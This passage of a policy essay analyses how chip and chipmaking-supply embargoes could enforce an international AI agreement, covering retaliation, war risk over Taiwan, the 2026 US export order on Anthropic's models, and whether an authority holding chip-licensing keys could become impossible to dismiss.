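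A state with a chokepoint of its own is partly protected from an embargo, because it can retaliate and make joining more expensive. In the earlier example of a supplier at a chokepoint, giving up $10 billion in sales was worthwhile if a successful project would do the supplier more than $100 billion of damage. If retaliation cost the supplier another $90 billion, the damage would have to exceed $1 trillion.

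China would lose little by withholding rare earths and magnets in retaliation, since they earn it only a few billion dollars a year. It can also single out one supplier country. In February 2026, in a dispute over Japanese rearmament, it restricted exports to some Japanese organisations and put 20, including Subaru, on a watch list. Japan supplies most of the photoresist SMIC needs, so it would be an obvious target for retaliation against an AI embargo.

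But retaliation, like an embargo, weakens over time. After China held back rare earths during a territorial dispute in 2010, Japan found other sources and cut its dependence on China from about 90% to about 60% over the next decade. Suppliers that expect to have to cut off chips could stockpile rare-earth magnets beforehand, probably for much less than a defector would spend on stockpiling chips.

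### Nexperia

Even cheap chips can give a state this kind of protection. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple components that often cost a few cents and go into almost every car. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions because it feared Wingtech was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court soon suspended Nexperia's chief executive.

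China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70% of the company's products. By the end of October, Honda had halted a factory in Mexico for lack of parts. China began allowing some shipments in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19, seven weeks after issuing it.

The court kept its own measures in place, and Nexperia is still divided. Its court-appointed managers say Wingtech now controls the Chinese subsidiaries and has in effect separated them from the rest of the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace them. *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that the company is also seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, which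 it accuses of building a rival supply chain in China.

The Netherlands is also the only source of EUV machines, so an AI embargo on a state with its own chip factories would depend heavily on Dutch ministers. They now know that a dispute over one company can stop car factories on another continent within a month. They may therefore want a promise of help from other members before they agree to cut off a much larger Chinese industry.

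### The Shenzhen summit

China again threatened to retaliate after an American rule of November 16, 2026 restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad. The next day its foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

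The rule strained an unwritten bargain. As Stan (2026) describes it in *China weighs response to US chip curbs before Trump summit*, the United States would hold off on new technology restrictions and China would keep exporting critical minerals. China's pause on the gallium ban was due to end on November 27, so China could have restored the ban by letting the pause expire.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In September,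 they had agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). These agreements don't limit how large a model either country may train, and neither government has announced inspections or penalties.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) notes that the chip dispute remained unresolved and that the wider trade truce runs only until January 10. But China extended its pause on the gallium ban on November 24, so at least on minerals it had not carried out its threat, while the United States kept its rule.

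This is some evidence that a chokepoint protects its owner less reliably than the events of 2025 suggest. China may have decided that rented chips were not worth a trade war, or it may be saving the threat for January. An embargo aimed at a Chinese national AI project would provoke China much more than a rule about data centres in Malaysia.

### Why a cut-off could start a war

A state that expects to grow weaker has a reason to fight while it is still strong. In a dispute over something worth 1 to each of two rivals, where a war would cost each of them 0.1, a defector with a 50% chance of winning today can expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting now. If a chip embargo will cut that chance to 20% within a few years, the rival will by then concede at most 0.3, which is what it would expect to lose in a war (a 20% chance of defeat plus the 0.1 cost of fighting). The rival could promise more now,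 but the defector couldn't enforce that promise once it was weaker, so it does better by attacking now.

The most famous example is the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. In July, Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, which put them closer to the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. President Franklin Roosevelt responded by freezing Japanese assets in the United States, and the British and Dutch took similar steps.

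Roosevelt had meant to let some oil through. But each purchase needed a licence to release the money, and officials led by Dean Acheson at the State Department granted none. Roosevelt let this total embargo stand, apparently because he feared looking like an appeaser, according to The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy*.

The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that Japan expected its fuel oil to run out in two years. To get American oil again, Japan would have had to leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw its troops from China and Indochina. It attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, nineteen weeks after the freeze, and began conquering South-east Asia at the same time.

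Historians disagree about how much the embargo contributed to the war between Japan and the United States. According to Friar Musings' *The Historiography of 1941* (2026), a blogger's survey of the debate, the first historians to write about it, including Herbert Feis and Samuel Eliot Morison, held Japan solely responsible and saw American policy as defensive. But Pash says in *The China Card* that Feis emphasised rigid American diplomacy and bureaucratic infighting. Charles Beard accused Roosevelt of secretly manoeuvring Japan into war. Robert Butow rejects that theory in *Prologue Magazine* and accuses its supporters of ignoring the rules of scholarship.

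Jeffrey Record, whose work the Star-Advertiser discusses, takes a position in between. He calls Japan a "serial aggressor state" but thinks the United States badly miscalculated when it tried to deter Japan by imposing harsh sanctions and moving its fleet to Pearl Harbor. According to Nakagawa's *Japan-U.S. Trade and Rethinking the Point of No Return*, a seven-volume Japanese study from 1963 starts with the 1931 invasion of Manchuria and identifies no single point of no return.

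The embargo's effect on the date of the war is easier to show than its role in causing the war. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and many of its leaders already wanted the resources of the Dutch East Indies. But the shrinking oil stock gave them a deadline, because each month of negotiation would leave the navy less able to fight.

Roosevelt got a total embargo without having ordered one, because oil could flow only if officials, including Acheson, kept approving it. Renewal licences and Belfield's chip agreement would also require continued approval, so an authority that used them could escalate a crisis just by failing to give it.

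### Taiwan

Japan could hope to capture oil fields and use them. A state short of chips would gain much less by capturing TSMC's factories in Taiwan, because the factories need foreign supplies and engineers, and ASML may be able to remotely disable its machines there.

But an attacker might be content to stop the factories from supplying anyone else. Chinese companies design about 1.1 million of the roughly 34 million H100-equivalents the world is making in 2026, and SMIC can make their processors without Taiwan. If Taiwan makes 90% of the rest, stopping its factories would cut world production to about 4.4 million a year and raise the Chinese share from 3% to 25%. Other countries would still have most of the existing chips, so the attacker's position would improve only gradually.

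China might not need to damage the factories. Taiwan stores so little of the gas its power stations need that a naval blockade could quickly force it to ration electricity.

A long embargo may also remove a reason to avoid war. When Chinese companies could buy TSMC's best chips, China would have lost that supply in a war. After years without the chips, it has less to lose. *Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) finds a similar effect in an economic model of Russia and Ukraine. In the model, Ukraine's decoupling from Russia after 2014 reduced the damage a war would do to Ukraine's economy but made conflict more likely. The result comes from one model of one pair of countries, and Russia's reasons for invading went well beyond trade.

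China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than AI, and a chip embargo would be only one of many things its leaders considered. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States should "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major setbacks in relations, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). If an AI agreement depended on Taiwanese factories, its enforcement would be tied to the dispute most likely to lead to war between China and the United States.

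### Leaving room for a bargain

Supporters of denial can reply that a slow or partial cut-off leaves the defector something to negotiate for. In the example of the two rivals, if an embargo cut the defector's chance of winning from 50% to 35%, its rival would still be willing to concede up to 0.45 later. That is more than the 0.4 the defector could expect from fighting now, so a peaceful deal is possible, though not certain.

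Denial can also prevent a war. McCormack and Pascoe (2017), in *Sanctions and Preventive War*, show that a state worried about a rival's growth can use sanctions to slow that growth instead of attacking. According to Peace Science Digest's summary, *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, moderate sanctions make war less likely, while very weak or very destructive ones can make it more likely. With AI, other states might bomb a defector's data centre if the embargo did nothing to slow its progress, and the defector might attack first if the embargo was ruining its economy.

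History gives this reply some support. CoCom restricted Soviet technology for 45 years without provoking a war, although nuclear weapons were surely the main reason for that. The controls on China since 2022 have led to trade retaliation and summits, but no fighting.

Slow denial comes too late to stop a defector with enough chips, which finishes its training run while the bargaining goes on. The best compromise is probably to cut off the forbidden project quickly and completely, leave the rest of the country's trade alone, and announce at the start what would restore supply. Cutting off only the project is fairly easy with rented computing but much harder with chips, because a government can move them from hospitals and banks to its AI project.

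The risk of war also depends on the terms. In 1941 the United States asked Japan to give up conquests in China that it had been fighting over for four years. An AI authority could ask for much less, perhaps that the defector end one training run and readmit inspectors. But if the defector's leaders believe that superintelligence will decide who dominates the world, they may see ending that run as a greater sacrifice than Japan's leaders saw in leaving China.

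### Who would supply the force

The authority running an AI agreement could work without soldiers, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, but the embargoes it called for would still depend on people who can use force. Customs officers open crates and hold back shipments, police arrest smugglers, and courts seize their property. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash from one smuggling network.

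This kind of force works only within a country's own borders. In November 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million in total. Wingtech replied that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (Global Times, 2026). The court can collect from the company's Dutch assets, but it can't send anyone to enforce the order at the factory in Dongguan.

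If a country refuses to police its own exporters, other states may have to intercept the goods on the way. The United Nations imposed an embargo on Iraq on August 6, 1990, four days after the invasion of Kuwait, and within three weeks authorised navies to stop ships. The embargo cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, but Iraq stayed in Kuwait until a military coalition drove it out.

Navies would be less useful for stopping chips, which can travel by air. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so servers holding 10,000 chips weigh around 160 tonnes and would fit in two large cargo planes. Unless someone is willing to force down aircraft, inspectors have to find the chips before the planes take off.

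The chip factories also need military protection. Of the five supplier states in Belfield's chip agreement, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have defence treaties with the United States, and Taiwan relies on American weapons and the possibility of American help. If that protection looked doubtful, a powerful defector could threaten suppliers until they resumed sales.

So the authority may be unarmed, but the arrangement it belongs to relies on its members' police and armed forces. This has an advantage over giving the authority an army, because those forces answer to their own governments and the authority can't order them to attack a member. The disadvantage is that the arrangement relies most on the strongest military among its members, which would also be the hardest to restrain.

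Some proposals openly include force. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets members move from trade restrictions to military action. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, pairs supply controls with threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Under the other proposals, a defector would still have to consider that it might be attacked, because states can use force even if a treaty doesn't mention it.

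### Four possible defectors

How well denial works depends mostly on how many chips the defector has when it breaks the agreement. The table compares four defectors attempting a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at 40% utilization. It assumes all other supplier states cooperate, which is optimistic in the last two cases. The chip totals are illustrative, and the two largest assume a government could gather chips from many companies into one project.

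| | Small state | Gulf state | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents at the start | 1,000 | 200,000 | 1 million | 27 million |
| Time to finish the run | 8 years | 15 days | 3 days | Under 3 hours |
| Refusing new chips | Works | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| Refusing chipmaking supplies | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Takes months or years | Takes months or years |
| Closing cloud accounts | Works | Little effect | Affects only chips abroad | Almost no effect |
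| Renewal licences, if chips had them | Work | Work if weekly | Need Huawei's participation | Need a licensing body outside American control |
| Refusing fuel and power equipment | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |
| Likely retaliation | Weak | Oil, gas and perhaps helium | Rare earths, cheap chips, pressure on Taiwan | Export controls, finance, withdrawal of military protection |
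| Result | Prevents for about three years | Fails; delays larger runs | Fails; delays much larger runs | Fails; may slow later growth |

The small state has no chip factories and would have to rent most of its computing, so cloud companies can close its accounts before it finishes. Its own 1,000 chips need only about a megawatt, which a large diesel generator can supply, so cutting off fuel would do little.

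Even this state would need less than eight years, because training methods improve. If the effective capacity of its chips grows 2.7-fold each year, its best plan is to wait about two years and then train for one. In about three years, it would have a model as good as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today. Denial therefore prevents the dangerous system only if the authority uses those three years to remove the chips or settle the dispute. If a powerful ally sent the state another 10,000 chips, the state could finish in under nine months.

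A Gulf state with large imported data centres is a harder case. In 2025 American companies announced a one-gigawatt AI site in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts, enough to power about 200,000 H100-equivalents, due in 2026. If the host government took over such a site, it could finish the run in about 15 days, and foreign suppliers would have almost no way to stop it. Withdrawing the foreign engineers might cause faults, but probably not soon enough.

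Licences that had to be renewed weekly would stop the chips when the run was at most half finished, provided the state had not hoarded unused operations or broken the locks. Without such licences, denial can delay only larger projects. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take nearly five months on the same chips, and the state could not make more chips or easily buy them.

If China could bring together a million H100-equivalents, it could finish the same run in three days and a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in a month. It would probably need longer, because its chips belong to many companies and Huawei's are difficult to train on. Even so, an embargo that starts after the breach is unlikely to stop a run of that size. Cutting off memory, photoresist and servicing would reduce how many chips China could add and delay projects that need ten or a hundred times more computing. China could use that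 time to retaliate by withholding rare earths or to put pressure on Taiwan, and the suppliers would have to endure this for years.

The United States would be the hardest to stop. The other suppliers could seriously damage its chip industry, which depends on Taiwanese processors, South Korean memory and Dutch EUV machines. Over several years, a cutoff would slow the growth of American computing power, although TSMC's Arizona factories, Intel and Micron would keep producing chips. But the United States already has enough chips to complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about a day. To slow larger runs, Taiwan would have to refuse chips to the country it relies on to help deter a Chinese invasion.

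## Whether control of supply becomes a power that cannot be removed

Cutting off supplies works best against a small state with few chips of its own. Such a state would also be the least able to resist an authority that used the threat of a cut-off for its own purposes. A critic of denial can extend this worry into an argument that members could never dismiss an authority strong enough to stop an AI race:

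1. To stop a race, the authority must control something its members can't replace.
2. It can withhold that supply from members that try to dismiss it.
3. Members fear losing the supply, so they don't try.
4. An authority with effective control therefore keeps it permanently.

The argument applies even if the authority has no army and no bad intentions at the start. An agreement might last for decades, and only one leadership in that time would have to want to stay in power.

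Denial works only if a defector can't replace the supply it loses. But a defector usually acts alone, while members that want to dismiss the authority can act together. If Belfield's five supplier states all refuse to sell to one country, it has no other seller, but the five already have the factories they would need to get rid of the authority. A supply can therefore be irreplaceable for every likely defector but replaceable by the members as a group, unless the authority holds the supply itself.

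### Advising, owning and signing

An authority that only advises has no supplies to withhold. Under Belfield's chip agreement, an agency reports which countries comply, and the supplier states decide what to ship. If the agency declared that every country that voted to abolish it was breaking the rules, the suppliers could ignore that finding and keep shipping.

An authority would be stronger if it owned the chip factories, as the international agency in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have owned atomic plants. It could stop deliveries to rebellious members. But each factory would be in some country's territory, and that country's police could seize it. The rebels would also keep the chips they already had, which wear out slowly.

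Signing keys are more dangerous. A key is only a long number, so the authority can keep it anywhere and rebels have no factory to occupy. If every chip needed a new licence each week, the authority could shut down a rebel's data centres, including those that hospitals and banks use, within about a week by withholding licences.

| What the authority does | What it could withhold from rebels | When they would feel it | Who could stop it |
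|---|---|---|---|
| Advises supplier states | Nothing by itself | Only if suppliers go along | Any major supplier |
| Owns the chip factories | New chips | Over several years | Countries where the factories stand |
| Signs renewal licences alone | The use of every licensed chip | Within days or weeks | Nobody, unless the rebels can break the locks |

Keeping supplies under national control moves this power to the supplier states but does not remove it. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how states gain such power. Many economic networks grow around a few hubs, and a state can use a hub to coerce others if it has legal authority over the hub and suitable domestic institutions. It can deny rivals access (the "chokepoint effect") or collect valuable information from what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect"). The paper's two main cases are the internet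 and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments.

The United States meets both conditions for AI chips, since its law covers foreign factories that use American tools and its officials can refuse licences without asking Congress. An advisory authority meets neither, and if members abolished it, they would still need American permission to buy chips. They needed that permission before any agreement existed, so this is a weak argument against an agreement. But an American refusal would be harder to resist if an international body had approved it.

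### Who can dismiss the Council

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts its authority under the United States and China, the Executive Council's first members. The Council appoints the technical body's Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall them. Council members also fund the budget. The two countries can therefore remove the technical body if they agree. If they disagree, either can probably keep a Director-General it likes in office until the term ends, because the Council acts by consensus.

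The other members have far less control. They can recommend amendments, but Scher and colleagues' draft doesn't oblige the Council to adopt any, and an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees on it. The treaty has no end date, and leaving it means giving up AI hardware. The draft also lists remote deactivation among the possible ways to verify how members use their chips, which would let the Council disable chips whose use it couldn't check. The United States and China could each veto an order against themselves, a protection no other country starts with.

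For most countries, then, this Council would be about as permanent as the critic's argument predicts, but it would be much less permanent for the United States or China. Either could break the treaty and keep its chips, and the other members' supply cut-offs would take years to have much effect.

### The risk of going first

Members might leave an unpopular authority in place because none wants to challenge it first. Suppose being cut off would harm a country ten times as much as removing the authority would benefit it. That country should join a revolt only if it is at least 91% sure that enough others will join for the revolt to succeed (10 ÷ 11). An authority that almost every member dislikes could therefore survive for years, especially if members can't discuss their plans in private.

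The threat of a cutoff weakens as more members join a revolt against the authority. The authority can cut off one country as a warning to others and lose little. If it cuts off sixty, it loses their contributions and inspectors, and chip companies lose their customers. The supplier states would then have a strong reason to side with the rebels.

The harm from being cut off also depends on what the authority controls. A government that expects to lose only new chips can take the risk and negotiate while its old ones keep working, but one that expects its hospitals' computers to stop within a week probably can't. Unfortunately, the same speed makes renewal licences useful against a defector, because they take effect before it can adapt.

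### How dependence erodes

Even if nobody challenges the authority openly, members can reduce their need for what it controls. The economist Albert Hirschman's 1945 book studied the opposite process, in which Nazi Germany arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Geoeconomics and Rethinking the Logic of Trade* (2026), he argued that trade can benefit both sides and still give one of them political power. That power depends on how well the other country could find substitutes if the trade stopped. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) points out that Hirschman and later researchers mostly measured how much countries traded instead. For AI, that measure could be badly misleading, because a small country that imports a few thousand chips and can't make any is more dependent than China, which imports many more.

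Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model how countries respond to this kind of dependence. One country, the hegemon, controls an input that the others use. The others first decide how much to invest in alternatives at home. The hegemon then makes demands and threatens to cut off anyone who refuses. A target gives in as long as

V − T ≥ V<sub>0</sub>

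where V is what the target earns with access to the input, T is the cost of meeting the demands, and V<sub>0</sub> is what it would earn without access. The hegemon can therefore demand up to V − V<sub>0</sub>.

Suppose a country has 100 with access to chips and 60 without. The hegemon can demand 40 in exchange for access, which leaves the country with 60 even though it keeps its chips. Now suppose the country spends 10 on a chip industry that would leave it with 95 if it were cut off. The hegemon can then demand only 5, and the country keeps 85 after paying for the industry. It is better off by 25, although it may never need to use the new factories.

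In the simplest version of the model, the countries go further and stop using the hegemon's input altogether, because they expect to lose all the benefit anyway. Every country ends up worse off than if nobody had been able to coerce the others. Clayton and colleagues treat this complete break as an extreme case and expect more moderate separation in general. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which having several suppliers protects a country from coercion but leads to duplication and lower efficiency.

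A small amount of diversification can help a lot. Clayton and colleagues find a large difference between controlling 95% of an input and controlling 85%, because the extra 10% gives a medium-sized economy a workable alternative. Under the cost formula for embargoes with s = 2, the input becomes 20 times as expensive if 95% of suppliers refuse to sell, but less than 7 times as expensive if 85% refuse.

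The critic's conclusion that this power would be permanent is therefore too strong if members are free to build alternative supplies. An authority that threatens its members gives them a reason to build them, as American controls did for China. But China's experience suggests that this takes a long time, even for a huge economy with a chip industry. For most countries, the authority's power might last twenty years, which is long enough to do a great deal of harm.

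The model also implies that an authority can preserve its power by limiting its demands. If the hegemon in the example makes a binding promise never to demand more than 10, the country keeps 90 without its own industry. It would keep only 85 if it built one, so it doesn't build. The hegemon collects 10 instead of 5. Both sides are better off, but the country stays dependent. An AI authority with a good record might likewise persuade its members that they don't need alternatives. Those members would then have no other source of supply if a later leadership found a way around the promise.

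### When building an alternative is illegal

Someone defending the critic's argument could reply that the authority may forbid the alternatives. In the model by Clayton and colleagues, the hegemon already tries to discourage them, because it can demand more from countries whose alternatives are worse. It might grant a country access only if that country uses less of its own product. An AI authority could go further and treat an unlicensed chip factory as a violation.

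It would have good reason to do so, because a state with a secret factory could supply a forbidden project for years. The draft treaty would halt AI chip production wherever monitoring is impossible, and the Council could cap how many chips the world makes each year. The treaty would also restrict research into better chipmaking or more efficient AI chips, and the technical body would decide which research to ban and which only to monitor.

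A new factory can protect a country from a bullying authority, but it can also help the country break the agreement. Inspectors can monitor what the factory makes, but they can't verify how a future government will use it. An honest authority and a power-hungry one would therefore have much the same reason to refuse permission to build it, and members would struggle to tell which they were dealing with.

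The longer it takes to replace the authority's supplies, the longer an embargo can restrain a defector, but the longer members would have to put up with a bad authority. If members could replace the supplies within two years, so could a defector, and an embargo would hold it back for only about that long. If replacing them took twenty years, an embargo could restrain a defector for that whole time, but members would also be stuck with a bad authority until then.

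This dilemma is hardest to avoid when one body controls the supply and also decides whether anyone may replace it. It is less severe if supplier states keep the factories, since they can dismiss the authority without building anything. Members would also have much less to fear from dismissing the authority if it could block large training runs but couldn't stop hospitals from running existing models. This narrower cut-off would require locks that can reliably distinguish the two uses, and these don't exist yet.

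### The American order against Anthropic

Power over supplies can also spread beyond its original purpose. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to them, anywhere in the world. This included its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models.

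The Commerce Department has often used letters like this to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented, since these models had not been under any export controls before. The order turned a tool for controlling hardware sales to foreign buyers into a way to withdraw an American company's product.

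The government acted quickly. War on the Rocks, a national security website, describes a 24-hour scramble that began when Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding. Anthropic said that the letter "did not provide specific details" of the security concern and that the weaknesses it knew of were minor and also found in other models. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and hadn't needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

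In late June the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, according to Aaj News' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The government then lifted the controls, and by July 1 Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). "Alignment" could mean that Anthropic fixed a security problem, but it could also cover almost anything else a government might want from an AI company.

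The order doesn't prove that the government abused its power, since the danger may have been real and the order lasted less than three weeks. Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they were right, because the government never published its reasons for the order. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that AI companies must now watch for "creative" uses of other laws, and quoted two lawyers who doubt that export controls were meant to cover AI models.

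The episode also had longer-term effects. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the government's arrangements for new AI models as a de facto licensing system, although the government had still not published the rules. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) had warned of something similar four days before the letter. It argued that the Trump administration increasingly governs by controlling access to important goods and networks, which lets it reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. A presidential order that month had proposed early access to new models for "trusted partners" without defining who could be one. The essay is openly hostile to the administration, but the partial release of Mythos 5 largely fit the pattern it describes.

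### What else an authority could demand

An international authority with similar power might face fewer checks than the US government does. Congress can question Kessler, companies can sue the Commerce Department, and voters can replace the president. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, and nobody elects their staff.

*A Framework for Geoeconomics*, which sets out an earlier model by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, lists what a hegemon can extract from its targets: higher prices, limits on imports, tariffs and political concessions. These need not concern the good the hegemon threatens to withhold. If losing its chips would cost a country 5% of its national income, the country would rather meet any demand that cost less. An authority that controlled the chip supply could therefore ask for a vote at the United Nations, a contract for a favoured company or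 the arrest of a critic.

Money might be the easiest thing for the authority to ask for. A licence fee of ten cents an hour on the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips would raise about $18 billion a year, around five times the regular budget of the United Nations. Members might accept the fee as a sensible way to pay for inspections, but they could then no longer weaken the authority by withholding contributions.

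Exemptions are another source of influence. Under the draft treaty, the technical body could permit training runs above the normal limit for purposes such as self-driving cars or medical technology, unless a Council member vetoed them. An exemption would give a company a large advantage over its competitors, and every government would want exemptions for its own firms, so the authority could use them to reward friends without threatening anybody.

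The technical body would also learn a lot about members. Before a mid-sized training run, a member would have to give it supervised access to all its code and data. Scher and colleagues include protections against copying, but they also require the technical body to pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the United States and China. This is an example of the panopticon effect. The two governments have a good reason to want the information, since neither would trust the technical body's word about the other. But they would also see the work of smaller members, which would get no such access to the two governments' work.

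Supplier states would notice unusual demands and might object. Members that are free to build alternatives would build them faster. Both checks are weaker if the demands start small or if a few powerful members benefit from them.

### Supervising chips without using them

Cutting off supplies appeals to people who don't want an international body to have powerful AI of its own. It is less clear that a body supervising most of the world's chips could remain without one. An authority that signs renewal licences can stop a data centre from working, but it can't make the data centre train a model for it. For that, it would need the operators' help, physical control of the building or a way to install its own software. Under the draft treaty, the owners keep their chips and inspectors only check how the owners use them.

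Some forms of inspection need a lot of computing, however. One method the draft lists is rerunning a member's declared work to see whether the results match. Rerunning a job takes about as many operations as doing it the first time, so checking 1% of the work on 20 million chips would keep about 200,000 chips busy. If the authority owned those chips and they were as powerful as H100s, it could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with them in about two weeks. It would be safer to do the checks on members' own chips, with several countries watching.

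An authority could also become powerful by switching off everyone else's chips. Suppose it has 10,000 chips for testing models, or 0.05% of the world's stock. If it could switch off 99.9% of the others, about 20,000 would remain, and the authority would have a third of the world's working chips. It would also need a good model to run on its chips. The draft lets the technical body ask for copies of models trained under supervision, but the treaty's limit would keep these well below the size of the best models companies already have. An authority willing to abuse its position might be able to steal one of the companies' models, since its inspectors would be inside the data centres.

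Members would still have their armies, and a government could seize or bomb the authority's cluster. This check is strong today but would weaken if armed forces came to depend on AI that the authority could switch off.

An authority that only inspects chips other people own and operate can probably do without AI-enabled force. If it also holds the only licensing keys and runs a large cluster of its own, its restraint would depend mostly on its staff, which is the problem that cutting off supplies was supposed to avoid.

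### Whether a race would concentrate power more

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the agreement they propose, which would gather chips in fewer places, monitor training runs and keep track of researchers. They argue that the alternative is worse. Without an agreement, they expect a private company, perhaps working with a government, to build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the system did what its owners wanted, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. An agreement would give everyone else time to create better institutions first.

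This is a good answer to somebody who thinks superintelligence is close and its builders could control it. Even a corrupt authority that can refuse people chips has much less power than a few people with an obedient superintelligence. But Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could control such a system, and mainly fear that it would kill everyone. If they are right, survival is the strongest reason to accept the authority, and the comparison between two kinds of tyranny matters less.

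The reply is less convincing to people who expect a slower race with many competitors. Open-weight models are only months behind the best public closed ones, so for now no group of ten people controls this technology. That could change if one company's AI started improving itself quickly, or if companies kept their best models secret. Someone who thinks neither is likely could reasonably see the authority as the greater danger.

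The comparison also depends on how long the authority lasts. A race may be most dangerous within the first few years, while an authority with no end date stays dangerous for as long as it exists. If there were a 1% chance each year that somebody would capture it and make it permanent, the total risk would be about 10% over ten years and 40% over fifty. These figures are only illustrative, but Scher and colleagues say their pause might last for decades. An agreement might be much safer than a race over the first ten years, but the difference might be smaller over fifty.

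The comparison is also of little help in choosing between agreements. Scher and colleagues suggest safeguards such as shared control, narrow powers and transparency, but discuss them mainly as limits on governments' powers at home. They say much less about how a hundred smaller members could get rid of a Council that two countries control. If a race is dangerous because it could leave a few people in charge, that is also a reason to prefer an agreement that members can end to one they can't, provided both would stop the race.

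The danger they describe could also return when the pause ends. One condition they suggest for lifting the restrictions is a single, globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Whoever controlled the world's chips then would have a large say in who ran the project. If the agreement's members could no longer replace whoever controlled the chips, the agreement would only have delayed the concentration of power it was meant to prevent.

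## Rules and designs meant to keep the power removable

Before members create an authority they want to be able to dismiss, they have to settle whether it can still stop a single defector and what happens to everyone's chips if they abolish it. Most safeguards help with one of these problems but make the other worse. Members can safely abolish an authority that can't cut anyone off, but it can't stop a race. If every chip needs the authority's permission to run, it can stop almost any defector, but closing it may stop the chips too.

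### Seven keys

The authority can share the signing keys with others. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the power to set a chip's rules could lie with anyone from its owner to a quorum of states. Suppose seven governments each hold a key, and chips accept a message only if five of them have signed it. If the message is a renewal licence, three governments can stop a chip by refusing to sign, because only four signatures are left. If it is a revocation order, five governments must agree to stop the chip, so three can block the order.

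| Signatures required, out of seven | Refusals that make a renewal fail | Signatures that revoke | Refusals that block a revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Members can make a chip equally hard to stop under a renewal system or a revocation system by setting a different threshold for each. With seven members, a renewal licence that needs three signatures fails only if five governments withhold theirs, and a revocation order can also be set to require five governments. The systems still differ when a government does nothing, because its inaction counts towards stopping a chip that needs a renewal but not towards stopping one that needs a revocation order.

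Missed signatures matter more when licences expire quickly. If each government missed one weekly signing in ten, independently of the others, a renewal that needed five signatures would fail a little more than once a year, and one that needed three would fail about once a century. Both figures are optimistic, because governments would tend to miss signings at the same time, for example during a war.

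A low threshold makes renewals more reliable but also helps defectors. If three signatures are enough, a defector that holds a key needs only two other key holders to sign to keep its chips running. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers the extreme case, in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough, so all of them would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. That would protect a small country with an ally among the major states, but no one could cut off a major state, because it could sign its own licences.

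### When nobody signs any more

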